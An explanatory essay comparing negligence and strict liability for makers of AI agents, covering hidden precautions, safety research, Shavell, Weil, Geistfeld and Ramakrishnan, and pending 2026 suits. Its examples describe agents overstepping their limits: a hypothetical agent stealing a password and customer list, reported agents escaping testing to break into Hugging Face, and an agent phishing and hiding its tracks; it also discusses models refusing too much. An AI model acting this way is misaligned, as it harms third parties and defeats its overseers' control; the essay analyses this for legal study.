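# Hidden precautions and safety research under negligence and strict liability for AI agents

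## The two liability rules and the precautions of an agent maker

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm claim compensation from whoever caused it. Its two main liability rules are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the level of precaution a court requires, and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it took due care. Lawyers and economists have compared the two rules for more than fifty years, mostly with cars, factories and explosives in mind. The comparison now matters for companies that build AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human direction. The liability rule affects how much such a company spends on making its agents safe and what it spends the money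 on.

Suppose an online furniture shop subscribes to an agent and tells it to grow the business. Over a weekend the agent takes an employee's password from an exposed file server at a delivery company, uses it to log in and copy the customer list, and sends every customer a discount code. Nobody at the shop asked for that, and the developer (the company that trained the agent's model and decided to release it) didn't know about it until Monday. The delivery company spends $2 million on investigators, customer notices and new systems, and it sues the developer.

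Under strict liability the delivery company has to prove that the agent took the password and that the break-in cost it $2 million. The dispute is about one weekend's events, though the server logs may be patchy. Under negligence the company has to prove all of that and also prove facts about the developer's own work. It must identify a precaution the developer left out, persuade the court that a reasonable developer would have taken it against a foreseeable risk, and show that it would have stopped the theft. The developer will answer that it tested the agent for three months and never saw it steal a password. If the court finds that this testing was reasonable care, the delivery company bears the $2 million loss, even though nobody disputes that the developer's agent caused it.

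### Due care and activity level

The best-known test of due care comes from an American judge, Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault because the attendant was ashore when the barge broke loose in New York harbour. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If B is smaller than P × L, omitting the precaution is negligent. Economists read P as the drop in probability that the precaution brings about, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. Juries seldom hear the formula. Judges instead ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the Hand comparison is one interpretation of that question.

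Here are invented figures for the agent, per customer per year. The filter is software that stops the agent from using any password the customer did not supply.

| Precaution | Cost of care | Chance of a $2 million theft | Expected loss | Care plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Filter | $40,000 | 1% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Filter and human review | $130,000 | 0.5% | $10,000 | $140,000 |

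The filter costs $40,000 and cuts the expected loss by $60,000, so a developer without it is negligent on Hand's test. Human review costs a further $90,000 and cuts the expected loss by only $10,000, so a court applying the test would not require it.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the general version. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The social aim is to minimize x + p(x)h, and x* is the level of care that does so. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, so its cheapest choice is x*. Under negligence, with due care set at x*, the injurer pays for the harm only if it spends less than x* on care, so it spends x* and no more. In the table, a strictly liable developer compares the figures in the last column and picks the filter. A developer under negligence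 compares $80,000 without the filter to $40,000 with it, and also picks the filter.

So in the simplest model the two rules produce the same care. They differ in who bears the remaining $20,000 of expected loss, and this affects the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity someone carries on, not how carefully. Suppose one more customer would bring the developer $50,000 a year before safety costs. Under negligence the developer spends $40,000 on the filter, keeps $10,000 and signs the customer up. Under strict liability it expects to pay $60,000 for the filter and the remaining losses, so it turns the customer away. This is the right result here, because the deployment costs more than it yields once the delivery company's losses count. Negligence law could in theory cover activity levels too, but Shavell suggests that it mostly does not because courts would have trouble working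 out the right amount of an activity, or even the actual amount. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have sold 6,000 subscriptions instead of 10,000 than whether it should have installed a filter.

The size of this effect depends on how much harm remains after due care. If a filter brought the risk close to zero, activity levels would hardly matter. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, writes that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties, companies have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

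Victims can take care as well. The delivery company left a password on an exposed server, and it has less reason to remove it if strict liability guarantees full compensation. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim loses the claim. Shavell shows that this defence gives both sides reason to take proper care. But no rule based only on care can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, because whichever side does not bear the remaining loss will engage in its activity too much.

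### What a court can verify

The equal-care result assumes that the court can do what each rule requires. In Shavell's model, a court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, though in practice it also needs to know the cause. Under negligence, it must also work out the best level of care and find out what care the defendant took. This is manageable for the filter, since whether the software was running that weekend is a yes-or-no question and an expert can test the software.

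Much of what a developer does is harder to prove in court. Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a judge. Facts are often observable but not verifiable. The developer's engineers know whether the people who tested the agent were inventive or just worked through a checklist, and a large customer that sends its own security staff to visit may form a fair idea too. A jury has to judge the quality of the testing from a timesheet showing 400 hours and the testimony of two experts who disagree.

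A verifiable precaution is one whose presence and adequacy a party can prove to a court at reasonable cost. A hidden precaution lowers risk, but a court cannot establish that it was there or that it was good enough. For agents, proving adequacy matters most, because developers keep plenty of records showing that they took some precaution. Shavell's example of hidden care is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. He argues that the due-care standard excludes such care, so strict liability is the only one of the two rules that rewards it.

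### Four kinds of precaution

In the table, care was a single choice with a price, but a real developer makes many choices at once. Four of them most directly affect whether an agent steals a password.

Depth of testing is how far the developer goes before release in trying to make the agent misbehave. A shallow test might give the agent a few hundred standard tasks with passwords within reach and count how often it steals them. A deeper test might run the agent for days in a realistic copy of a business, set it sales targets it cannot honestly meet, remove signs that it is being tested, and pay people to review what it did. Two test programmes with the same number of runs can differ greatly in how much misbehaviour they would find.

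Propensity research studies what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. For example, an ability test measures whether an agent can get into a server when told to, while propensity researchers study whether it will do so when told only to grow a furniture shop and the server happens to be useful. They also look for causes, such as whether training that rewarded finished tasks led the model to treat a login page as one more obstacle. The findings prevent harm only if the developer changes the training, the tests or the release plan because of them, but without them the developer may not know which tests to run.

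After testing, the maker can monitor the agent in use. Software scans what the agent does for customers, staff review the actions the software flags, and someone has the authority to halt a run. Monitoring could have detected on Saturday morning that the agent was logging in with a password the shop had never given it. The maker has to pay for monitoring as long as the agent is in service, and false alarms annoy customers whose agents were doing nothing wrong.

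Robustness of behaviour is the degree to which the agent stays within bounds when conditions change, such as when a task is longer, a tool is unfamiliar, or a web page contains malicious instructions. An agent that declines to use a stolen password a thousand times in testing may still use one on the third day of an unsupervised job. The other three precautions are things the developer does, whereas robustness is a quality of the agent that the developer achieves through training and redesign, often making the agent somewhat slower or less useful.

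### The law and the pending cases

Accident law in the United States is mostly state law, and negligence is the default rule. Shavell notes that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. The American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law that courts often follow, limits this category to activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The delivery company would struggle to meet either condition, because a stolen customer list is not physical harm and business agents are becoming common.

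American law also applies strict liability to some product defects, most clearly when a single item leaves the factory different from its design. For a faulty design or a missing warning, most states apply a test much closer to negligence, such as whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Courts have not settled how far software counts as a product.

The European Union has gone further on that last point. A 2024 directive extends product liability without proof of fault to software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. It compensates only natural persons, so the delivery company could not use it.

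Lawyers expect American claims over rogue agents to depend on negligence. According to an explainer in The Indian Express, a plaintiff would need to prove that the company that created, tested or deployed the agent failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Defendants would probably reply that they took reasonable measures and could not have foreseen what the agent did. The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a human directing it. A new California law, Assembly Bill 316, stops companies that developed or used an AI system from blaming the technology itself. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury, so the law stops short of strict liability.

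Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that a negligence case could be hard to build when a model shows a harmful behaviour for the first time. Foreseeability may become easier to prove as more incidents occur.

Governments and a nonprofit brought the prominent legal actions now pending over rogue agents. Most stem from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

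Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over harms from ChatGPT. The complaint's ten counts include both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 28 September the state's attorney general brought agents into the case, citing the Hugging Face break-in and others. His motion, quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026), asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". Such an order would work more like a licensing rule than like either form of liability. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a late-October account of the state's campaign, mentions the request but no ruling on it.

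The day after Florida's motion, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, alleging a breach of the state's anti-hacking statute. The group wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's systems without authorization, but does not claim to have been hacked itself, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

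On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made public an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent both companies document demands of more than 50 pages on 14 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. In early November, Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported no formal action against either company. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that the logs show the systems following instructions and not acting on their own. If he is right, a company will find it harder to argue that its agent did something nobody could have expected.

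The newest case comes closest to a dispute about care. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community at large. Neither is an ordinary negligence claim, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reads much like one. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", faults the test environment and the monitoring, and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

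The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI said in a statement to the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was filed (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

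## The case for strict liability as a reward for hidden care

California's complaint lists precautions that OpenAI allegedly failed to take. The main economic argument for strict liability concerns precautions that could not be on such a list, because no plaintiff could show that the company had skipped them. Steven Shavell, the Harvard economist whose survey sets out the standard model of care, arrived at this argument in 1980 while studying how much people drive.

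### From activity level to safety research

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) added the amount of activity to the usual model. For an agent developer, let z be the number of subscriptions it sells and x its spending on care. Let a(x, z) be the developer's gain from those subscriptions after paying for care, and l(x) the expected loss to outsiders per subscription. The best outcome for society maximizes a(x, z) − z·l(x). A strictly liable developer pays z·l(x) in damages, so it maximizes the same expression. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages, so it leaves out the second term and sells too many subscriptions.

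Where companies compete, the effect works through prices. In Shavell's example, a taxi fare that leaves out the cost of pedestrians' injuries is too low, so people take too many rides. An agent subscription is also too cheap if its price leaves out the delivery company's losses, and shops will then use agents for jobs that aren't worth the risk.

Shavell shows that if courts cannot control the level of an activity, the best due-care standard is usually stricter than the efficient level of care, because the extra expense discourages the activity. This remedy is crude, because the extra money goes to precautions that are not worth their price.

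In his concluding comments he pointed out that the argument applies to any choice that courts leave out of the due-care standard, not only to the amount of activity, z. His example, for which he cited the legal scholar Richard Posner, was a firm's research into safety technology. If the standard of care ignores how much of this research a firm does, a firm under negligence will do too little. Propensity research fits this description closely, because a judge would find it very hard to say how many researchers a developer should employ to find out why its models steal passwords.

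Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, developed this one-paragraph remark into a general claim that strict liability encourages every kind of care, while negligence encourages only the kinds that courts can enforce well. A court may be unable to observe a precaution or may not know that it exists. Shavell's example of an unknown precaution is a new test that a blasting firm might have used to predict dangers, and a similar example could come from an AI company. A court may also know too little about costs and benefits to set a standard. A construction firm might keep an old crane because it knows that a plaintiff would struggle to prove a clear need for a newer one. A plaintiff would have similar difficulty proving that an AI company should have tested its agent more deeply.

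Shavell found the idea in the work of Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice. In 1881, Holmes discussed an English case about a reservoir that burst into a neighbour's coal mines. He observed that there is a limit to how closely a court can inquire into the details at trial, so the safest way to secure care might be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

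The economist Dari Mattiacci went further in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, defining a precaution as "care" if the negligence inquiry covers it and as "activity level" if it does not. He argues that the usual distinction between the two fails. For example, a man cycling home can take a long, safe path or a short, dangerous road. Choosing the path is a precaution, since it takes longer and lowers the risk, but it also reduces his activity on the road. Under Dari Mattiacci's definition, deep testing that no court examines counts as activity level, even though any engineer would call it care. The definition is useful because it directs attention to whether a court will examine a precaution rather than to what kind of precaution it is.

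### Two precautions, one of them hidden

Let x be the developer's spending on visible care and y its spending on hidden care. The chance of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either kind of spending rises, and an accident does harm h. The social goal is to minimize x + y + p(x, y)h. A strictly liable developer pays all three terms, so it has the same goal. It keeps spending on hidden care until another dollar would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar. Under negligence, the court checks only x. Once x meets the standard, the developer's expected liability is zero and it pays only x + y, so it minimizes its costs by setting y to zero.

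Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident. Documented testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance by 4 percentage points. Deeper testing, which no court can assess, costs another $1 million and cuts the chance by another 3 points. Courts treat documented testing as due care.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Society's total, and the developer's bill under strict liability | Developer's bill under negligence |
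|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Hidden depth only | $1m | 7% | $7m | $8m | $8m |
| Documented testing only | $2m | 6% | $6m | $8m | $2m |
| Both | $3m | 3% | $3m | $6m | $3m |

A developer under negligence pays for documented testing but not for added depth, because that would raise its spending from $2 million to $3 million. Outsiders are left with $6 million of expected harm, half of which the developer could have removed for the extra $1 million. A strictly liable developer pays for both precautions, because that minimizes its total cost of precautions and expected liability.

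In the table, a developer without documented testing pays for every accident. Under negligence law, it would pay only for accidents caused by its failure to do that testing, which account for 4 points of the risk here. Its expected damages would then be $4 million, not $10 million. That is still more than the testing's $2 million cost, so the developer's choice does not change. Dari Mattiacci notes that his conclusions also hold after this correction.

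The argument applies only to hidden precautions that reduce expected harm by more than they cost. If deeper testing mostly found failures that the documented tests had already caught, it might cut the risk by half a percentage point instead of 3. The developer would then be spending $1 million to prevent $500,000 of expected harm, which would not be worthwhile. Strict liability leaves the developer to judge which hidden precautions are worth their cost.

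The case for strict liability also depends on how well hidden the precaution is. Shavell concedes that an injurer who thinks a court might examine a precaution has some reason to take it, though perhaps not enough. Suppose that after an accident the court detects shallow testing with probability q, awards the full $100 million when it does, and never mistakes deep testing for shallow. A developer that skips deep testing then adds q × $6 million to its expected liability, so it will test deeply if q is above one in six. If the court awards damages only for accidents that deeper testing would have prevented, the added liability is q × $3 million and q must exceed one in three. Negligence can therefore induce a precaution even if courts would sometimes miss its omission. The case for strict liability is strongest where a court would almost never notice the omission, and it weakens as expert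 evidence and record-keeping improve.

The result also depends on assumptions about the rest of the legal system. The developer must pay for the harm in full, which a company facing bankruptcy would not do. Its agents must not bring outsiders benefits that it cannot charge for, because full liability could then make it sell too little. Victims must also be able to prove that the agent caused the harm, a question Shavell sets aside in his 2018 discussion of care. If they could trace only a quarter of accidents to the agent, the extra depth would cost the developer $1 million but save it only $750,000 in damages, so even a strictly liable developer would leave it out.

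Another assumption is that the developer in the table knows the extra depth removes 3 points of risk. A real developer has to estimate this reduction, and strict liability gives it a reason to estimate carefully but doesn't help it do so.

### Who should bear the remaining loss

Strict liability has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Someone has to administer damages after every accident, whereas under negligence a careful injurer pays nothing and the victim bears the loss. Victims who expect compensation may also take less care. Dari Mattiacci weighs these drawbacks against two drawbacks of negligence, the expense of examining the injurer's conduct and the harm from whatever the court does not examine. He concludes that the remaining loss should tend to fall on the party whose precautions matter more and are harder for a court to verify.

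In the example, leaving out hidden depth costs society $2 million, the difference between $8 million and $6 million. Strict liability is therefore the better rule unless its additional costs exceed $2 million plus whatever courts save by no longer examining the developer's care.

Dari Mattiacci uses the same comparison to explain why industrial law changed. Nineteenth-century railways were dangerous, but their precautions were simple enough for a court to check. The care taken by people crossing the line was harder to check, so negligence could be the better rule even though trains did most of the damage. As industrial processes grew more complex, companies' precautions became harder to check, and the law on industrial accidents and products moved towards strict liability. This is an interpretation of legal history, not a measurement. But if complexity is the deciding factor, a company that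 trains large AI models is a stronger candidate for strict liability than any nineteenth-century factory.

He also mentions a halfway rule, common in continental Europe, under which the defendant must prove that it took care. This helps when the defendant has cheap and convincing proof that the victim could not obtain, but it helps less when neither side can prove the precaution. If the court insists on proof of deep testing that the developer can never supply, the developer loses every case and the rule amounts to strict liability. If the court accepts a test log as proof, the developer will pay for the log rather than for deep testing.

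Negligence has an advantage on the victims' side, because a victim who bears the remaining loss has reason to take every kind of care, including kinds that no court would examine. Shavell calls this the mirror image of the advantage of strict liability, and he admits that theory alone cannot determine which advantage is greater. He thinks controlling injurers usually matters more. A blasting firm chooses its staff, its explosives, where to place the charges and how to warn people, while the neighbours mostly need only keep away. People who risk death or serious injury also have a strong reason to be careful under any liability rule.

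Neither point fully applies to break-ins by agents. The delivery company can also take many precautions, from changing passwords to closing off old servers, and its security is about as hard to judge as the developer's testing. Its loss is purely financial, and Shavell says his point about physical injury does not apply to such losses. A defence of contributory negligence would cover a password left on an exposed server, but it might not cover a security team's general carelessness. So the case for strict liability looks stronger for an agent that injures people than for one that steals data.

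### Weil's argument about frontier AI

Law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to the most capable AI models in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He starts from the standard economic account of pollution. Training and releasing such a model creates risks that fall partly on outsiders, and a company that does not bear those risks will do too little to reduce them. The usual remedy would be a tax, but nobody can measure how much risk one company's decisions add. Weil prefers liability because courts can more easily trace a harm to a particular system once it has occurred.

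He then applies the point about hidden care to research. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so society needs companies to look for new precautions as well as adopt the known ones. Weil expects negligence to require only well-established safety practices. Under strict liability, a company would gain from any discovery that reduced the harm it paid for, even one no court had heard of. He wrote the essay in reply to three authors who give tort law a smaller role than he does, but he notes that they agree with him on this point. One of them, Ramakrishnan (2026), has since argued that liability without regulation is inadequate and in some respects perverse.

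In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to review AI companies' decisions narrowly under negligence, as they do drivers' decisions. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, Weil expects a court to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. Strict liability would make the company pay for the consequences of both decisions. He calls the result "optimal rather than merely reasonable" precaution.

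The court in this example can see how heavy the SUV is, but it leaves the choice of vehicle out because of how judges understand negligence. Shavell's main examples instead concern facts that a court cannot discover or evaluate. The two-precaution model treats these cases alike, since the company gets no legal credit for the precaution in either, but they call for different reforms. Judges could decide to ask about the design of an AI model, and how far they already look beyond what other companies do depends on the law of custom. But they would have no way to learn how inventive a test team had been. Some of the measures that Weil hopes liability would encourage, such as changes to a system's architecture, are fairly visible. Others are harder to judge from outside, including research on alignment and on interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model.

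Weil's case is strongest for harm to third parties. If an agent deletes the furniture shop's own stock records, the shop has a reason to switch to another supplier, so the developer loses money even if no court intervenes. The delivery company is a third party with no subscription to cancel, so it cannot put the same pressure on the developer. But Shavell's 1980 article shows that customers may also fail to reward care they cannot observe. If diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning but cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, a restaurant that cleaned its kitchen properly could not charge more for its meals, so without liability it would not bother. A developer is in the same position with any customer that cannot inspect its testing.

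Weil also claims that strict liability is easier to administer than negligence, because a court would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Causation could still be a technical question, for instance when several agents were involved.

### The Rhode Island bills and a model law

American judges could not easily adopt Weil's rule on their own, because the Restatement reserves this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities. Shavell argued against that restriction in a 2018 article. A blasting firm deciding whether to train its staff compares the cost of training with the damages it would avoid, and this comparison is the same whether it is the only blasting firm in town or one of fifty. He looked for a similar restriction in many other countries and found none. In an influential French case of 1930, a shop's delivery truck struck a young girl. The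 court imposed liability even though driving a delivery truck was a very common activity and nobody could show that the driver had been negligent.

Shavell would keep the other requirement, that the activity be dangerous even with reasonable care. By reasonable care he means the care courts would accept in practice, not every precaution worth taking. The whole 6% risk that remains after documented testing would therefore count towards the danger, including the 3 percentage points that hidden depth could have removed. He takes a large remaining risk as a sign that strict liability might do some good, though he admits it is only a rough guide.

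Legislators can change the rule without waiting for the courts, and Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to do so. He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer had failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

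Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, and it is doubtful whether an agent knows or intends anything. Under the bill's presumption, a jury may infer the same state of mind from an agent's behaviour as it would from a person's, unless the defendant rebuts it.

Under SB 358, the delivery company in the furniture shop example would present the server logs and argue that a person who took the password and copied the list would have committed a tort. The trial would not examine how deeply the developer had tested, so deeper testing would benefit the developer by making such thefts rarer. According to the local news site What's Up Newp (2025), the bill's sponsor, Senator Victoria Gu, similarly said that responsibility for accidental harm would encourage developers to take appropriate precautions.

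The reward would still be smaller than in the table. A developer would owe nothing under the bill for harm that would not be a tort if a person caused it. It would also escape the new liability whenever the user could have foreseen the agent's conduct. As news of agents stealing passwords spreads, a developer could argue more convincingly that any shop should have foreseen it. The delivery company might then have a negligence claim against the shop, but the developer, the only party able to retrain the model, would owe less.

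FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *SB 358* (2025), lists the bill's last action as a committee recommendation in March 2025 to hold it for further study. A House bill from the same year, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), used the words "strictly liable" for developers of models above a certain size and cost. House members returned to the subject in February 2026 with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which defines an AI system broadly, without reference to size.

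In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for any state to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would treat the development of frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, as courts treat blasting. The institute writes in its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Because design, training and safety decisions happen inside a few laboratories, the institute considers proving negligence or a defect an impossible burden. That overstates the difficulty in the United States, where a plaintiff can demand internal documents before trial, though the documents may not show whether the testing was any good.

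The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of catastrophic harm. It defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. Companies that only use or distribute the model would be exempt. Existing claims, including negligence, would remain available.

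These thresholds exclude most of the cases discussed so far. It would take 500 thefts like the $2 million one in a year to reach $1 billion, even if a court counted the cost of cleaning up after a data theft as property damage. The $100 million accident in the table also falls outside unless it kills or injures enough people or disrupts critical infrastructure. For harm outside the thresholds, the bill would not increase the developer's reward for hidden depth. The developer might still gain from precautions against smaller harms that also lower the risk of a catastrophe, as some deep testing would. But the bill concentrates its incentive on the largest harms, which a company is least likely to be able to pay for in full.

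### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he reports that many tort scholars think the opacity of AI systems will usually make negligence impossible to prove, and that mainstream theory uses this to justify strict liability. Geistfeld doubts that the difficulty of proving fault is enough to justify it, and considers the theory biased towards its conclusion.

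Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, raises a more specific problem, which he calls a "perfection tax". It arises because the current Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended the product to do. This definition works for an airbag, which the manufacturer intends to inflate under certain physical conditions. If the airbag does so and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But AI developers tend to write their safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash then counts as a malfunction because the developer intended to prevent it, and the developer is strictly liable however carefully it designed the system and however unavoidable the failure.

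The figures from the table show how this could discourage precautions. Suppose a developer is considering a $2 million safeguard against the use of stolen passwords that would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 6%, and that no court would find the developer negligent for going without it. Without the safeguard, the developer pays nothing. If it adds the safeguard, every remaining accident counts as a malfunction, so it pays $2 million for the safeguard plus $6 million in expected damages. The safeguard saves society $2 million on balance but costs the developer $8 million.

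The malfunction rule rewards hidden care once the safeguard is in place. Another $1 million of deep testing would save the developer $3 million in damages, just as under ordinary strict liability. But the developer would still pay $6 million, while one that had never promised to stop password theft would pay nothing. Such a rule encourages companies to improve their existing safeguards and avoid announcing new ones.

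The perfection tax comes from making liability depend on the safeguard. If the developer is liable for all the harm its agent causes, with or without a safeguard, it pays $10 million without one and $8 million with one, so it adds the safeguard. Geistfeld's objection therefore has little force against the Future of Life Institute's bill, which covers any catastrophic harm that a model causes. It also largely doesn't apply to SB 358, where the test is whether a person who behaved like the agent would have committed a tort. The objection has more force against reforms that work through product law, such as the institute's draft *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which would classify frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether a model is defective. Whether that act created a perfection tax would depend on how courts applied those factors to a failed safeguard.

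Geistfeld's own remedy is to return to an older understanding of product liability, in which a defect is a performance failure that frustrates consumers' expectations. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, rather than whether it fell short of the developer's goal. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to remove all risk, so an accident would not by itself prove a malfunction, and adding an imperfect safeguard would no longer make the developer liable for every failure.

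This test depends on how the agent behaved, not on what the developer did, so it would keep some of the reward for hidden care. A developer whose shallow testing let through an agent much worse than people had been led to expect would have to pay, without anyone proving that the testing was shallow. The reward disappears when the agent's behavior is closer to what people expected. If the developer warns plainly that its agent will occasionally misuse a password, the developer may owe nothing for the occasional theft and has less reason to find out why the thefts happen. The furniture shop receives the warning and can decide whether to take the risk, but the delivery company bears the loss without having seen it. A court would have to decide whether the delivery company's expectations count too.

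## The case for negligence

Geistfeld starts from strict product liability and narrows it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School instead argues that negligence should remain the main liability rule for companies that develop AI models, as long as judges widen it in two ways. They should award compensation for some losses that negligence law does not now cover, and let juries infer carelessness from how a model behaved. The second change bears most directly on hidden care, because a jury could then find against a developer without hearing how thoroughly it had tested the model.

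One attraction of negligence is that it covers any activity that puts others at foreseeable risk, including a company's internal use of a model or careless storage that lets someone steal it. Product liability generally applies only after a sale, so it may not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing. But Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would make models less useful.

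### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but captures only part of the benefit. Economists call the rest an external benefit. Ramakrishnan expects general-purpose models to produce large external benefits, as computers and the internet did.

He gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people ask because they want to avoid an overdose, but a few want to take one. Suppose a year of these answers is worth $5 million to users, of which the developer collects $1 million in subscriptions. The answers also contribute to $2 million of harm, so society is $3 million better off if the model answers. A strictly liable developer compares $1 million of revenue with $2 million of damages and trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that weighed the full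 $5 million against the harm would find the answers reasonable. The developer would owe nothing, so it would let the model answer.

An agent can also refuse too much. A developer that had to pay for every stolen password might train its agent to avoid all login pages, including the ones its customers are entitled to use.

External benefits are a good reason to worry that strict liability would make models less helpful, but a much weaker reason to worry about its effect on testing and research. When a model refuses, users lose the most, so a strictly liable developer will make its model refuse too often. A developer that tests more deeply pays the $1 million itself, so it has no reason to test too much. Deeper testing could even reduce refusals, since a developer that knows when its agent steals passwords can restrict it only in those situations.

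Ramakrishnan's clearest cases involve misuse. In one, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he later breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If strict liability covered every harm a model contributed to, the original developer would pay in both cases, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept this. He adds that nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, which makes the risk hard to insure. Partly for this reason, courts have refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for other companies' defective products.

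But the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would not cover either case, because the beginner intended the theft and the university could have foreseen the wrong diagnosis. The objection is stronger against the Future of Life Institute's model law, to the extent that it makes developers pay for catastrophes that other people cause with their models.

Some supporters of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan replies that courts could not decide which capabilities qualify without making the judgments that negligence already requires. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. They differ in how likely they are to cause serious harm, so releasing the first needs a stronger justification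 than releasing the last. He thinks courts should weigh that justification directly. Releasing a model that helps some attackers could still be right if it helps defenders more, but under strict liability the defenders' gain would not count. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by defining the harm instead of the capability, as the institute does with its thresholds for deaths and monetary damage, but the developer would still get no credit for the benefits to defenders.

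### The subsidy reply

Supporters of strict liability propose to address external benefits with a subsidy. Shavell argued in 2018 that combining the two is the right response in principle. The developer would then bear the full harm through damages and receive the full benefit through the subsidy. Weil makes the same proposal for AI and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of development that benefit outsiders.

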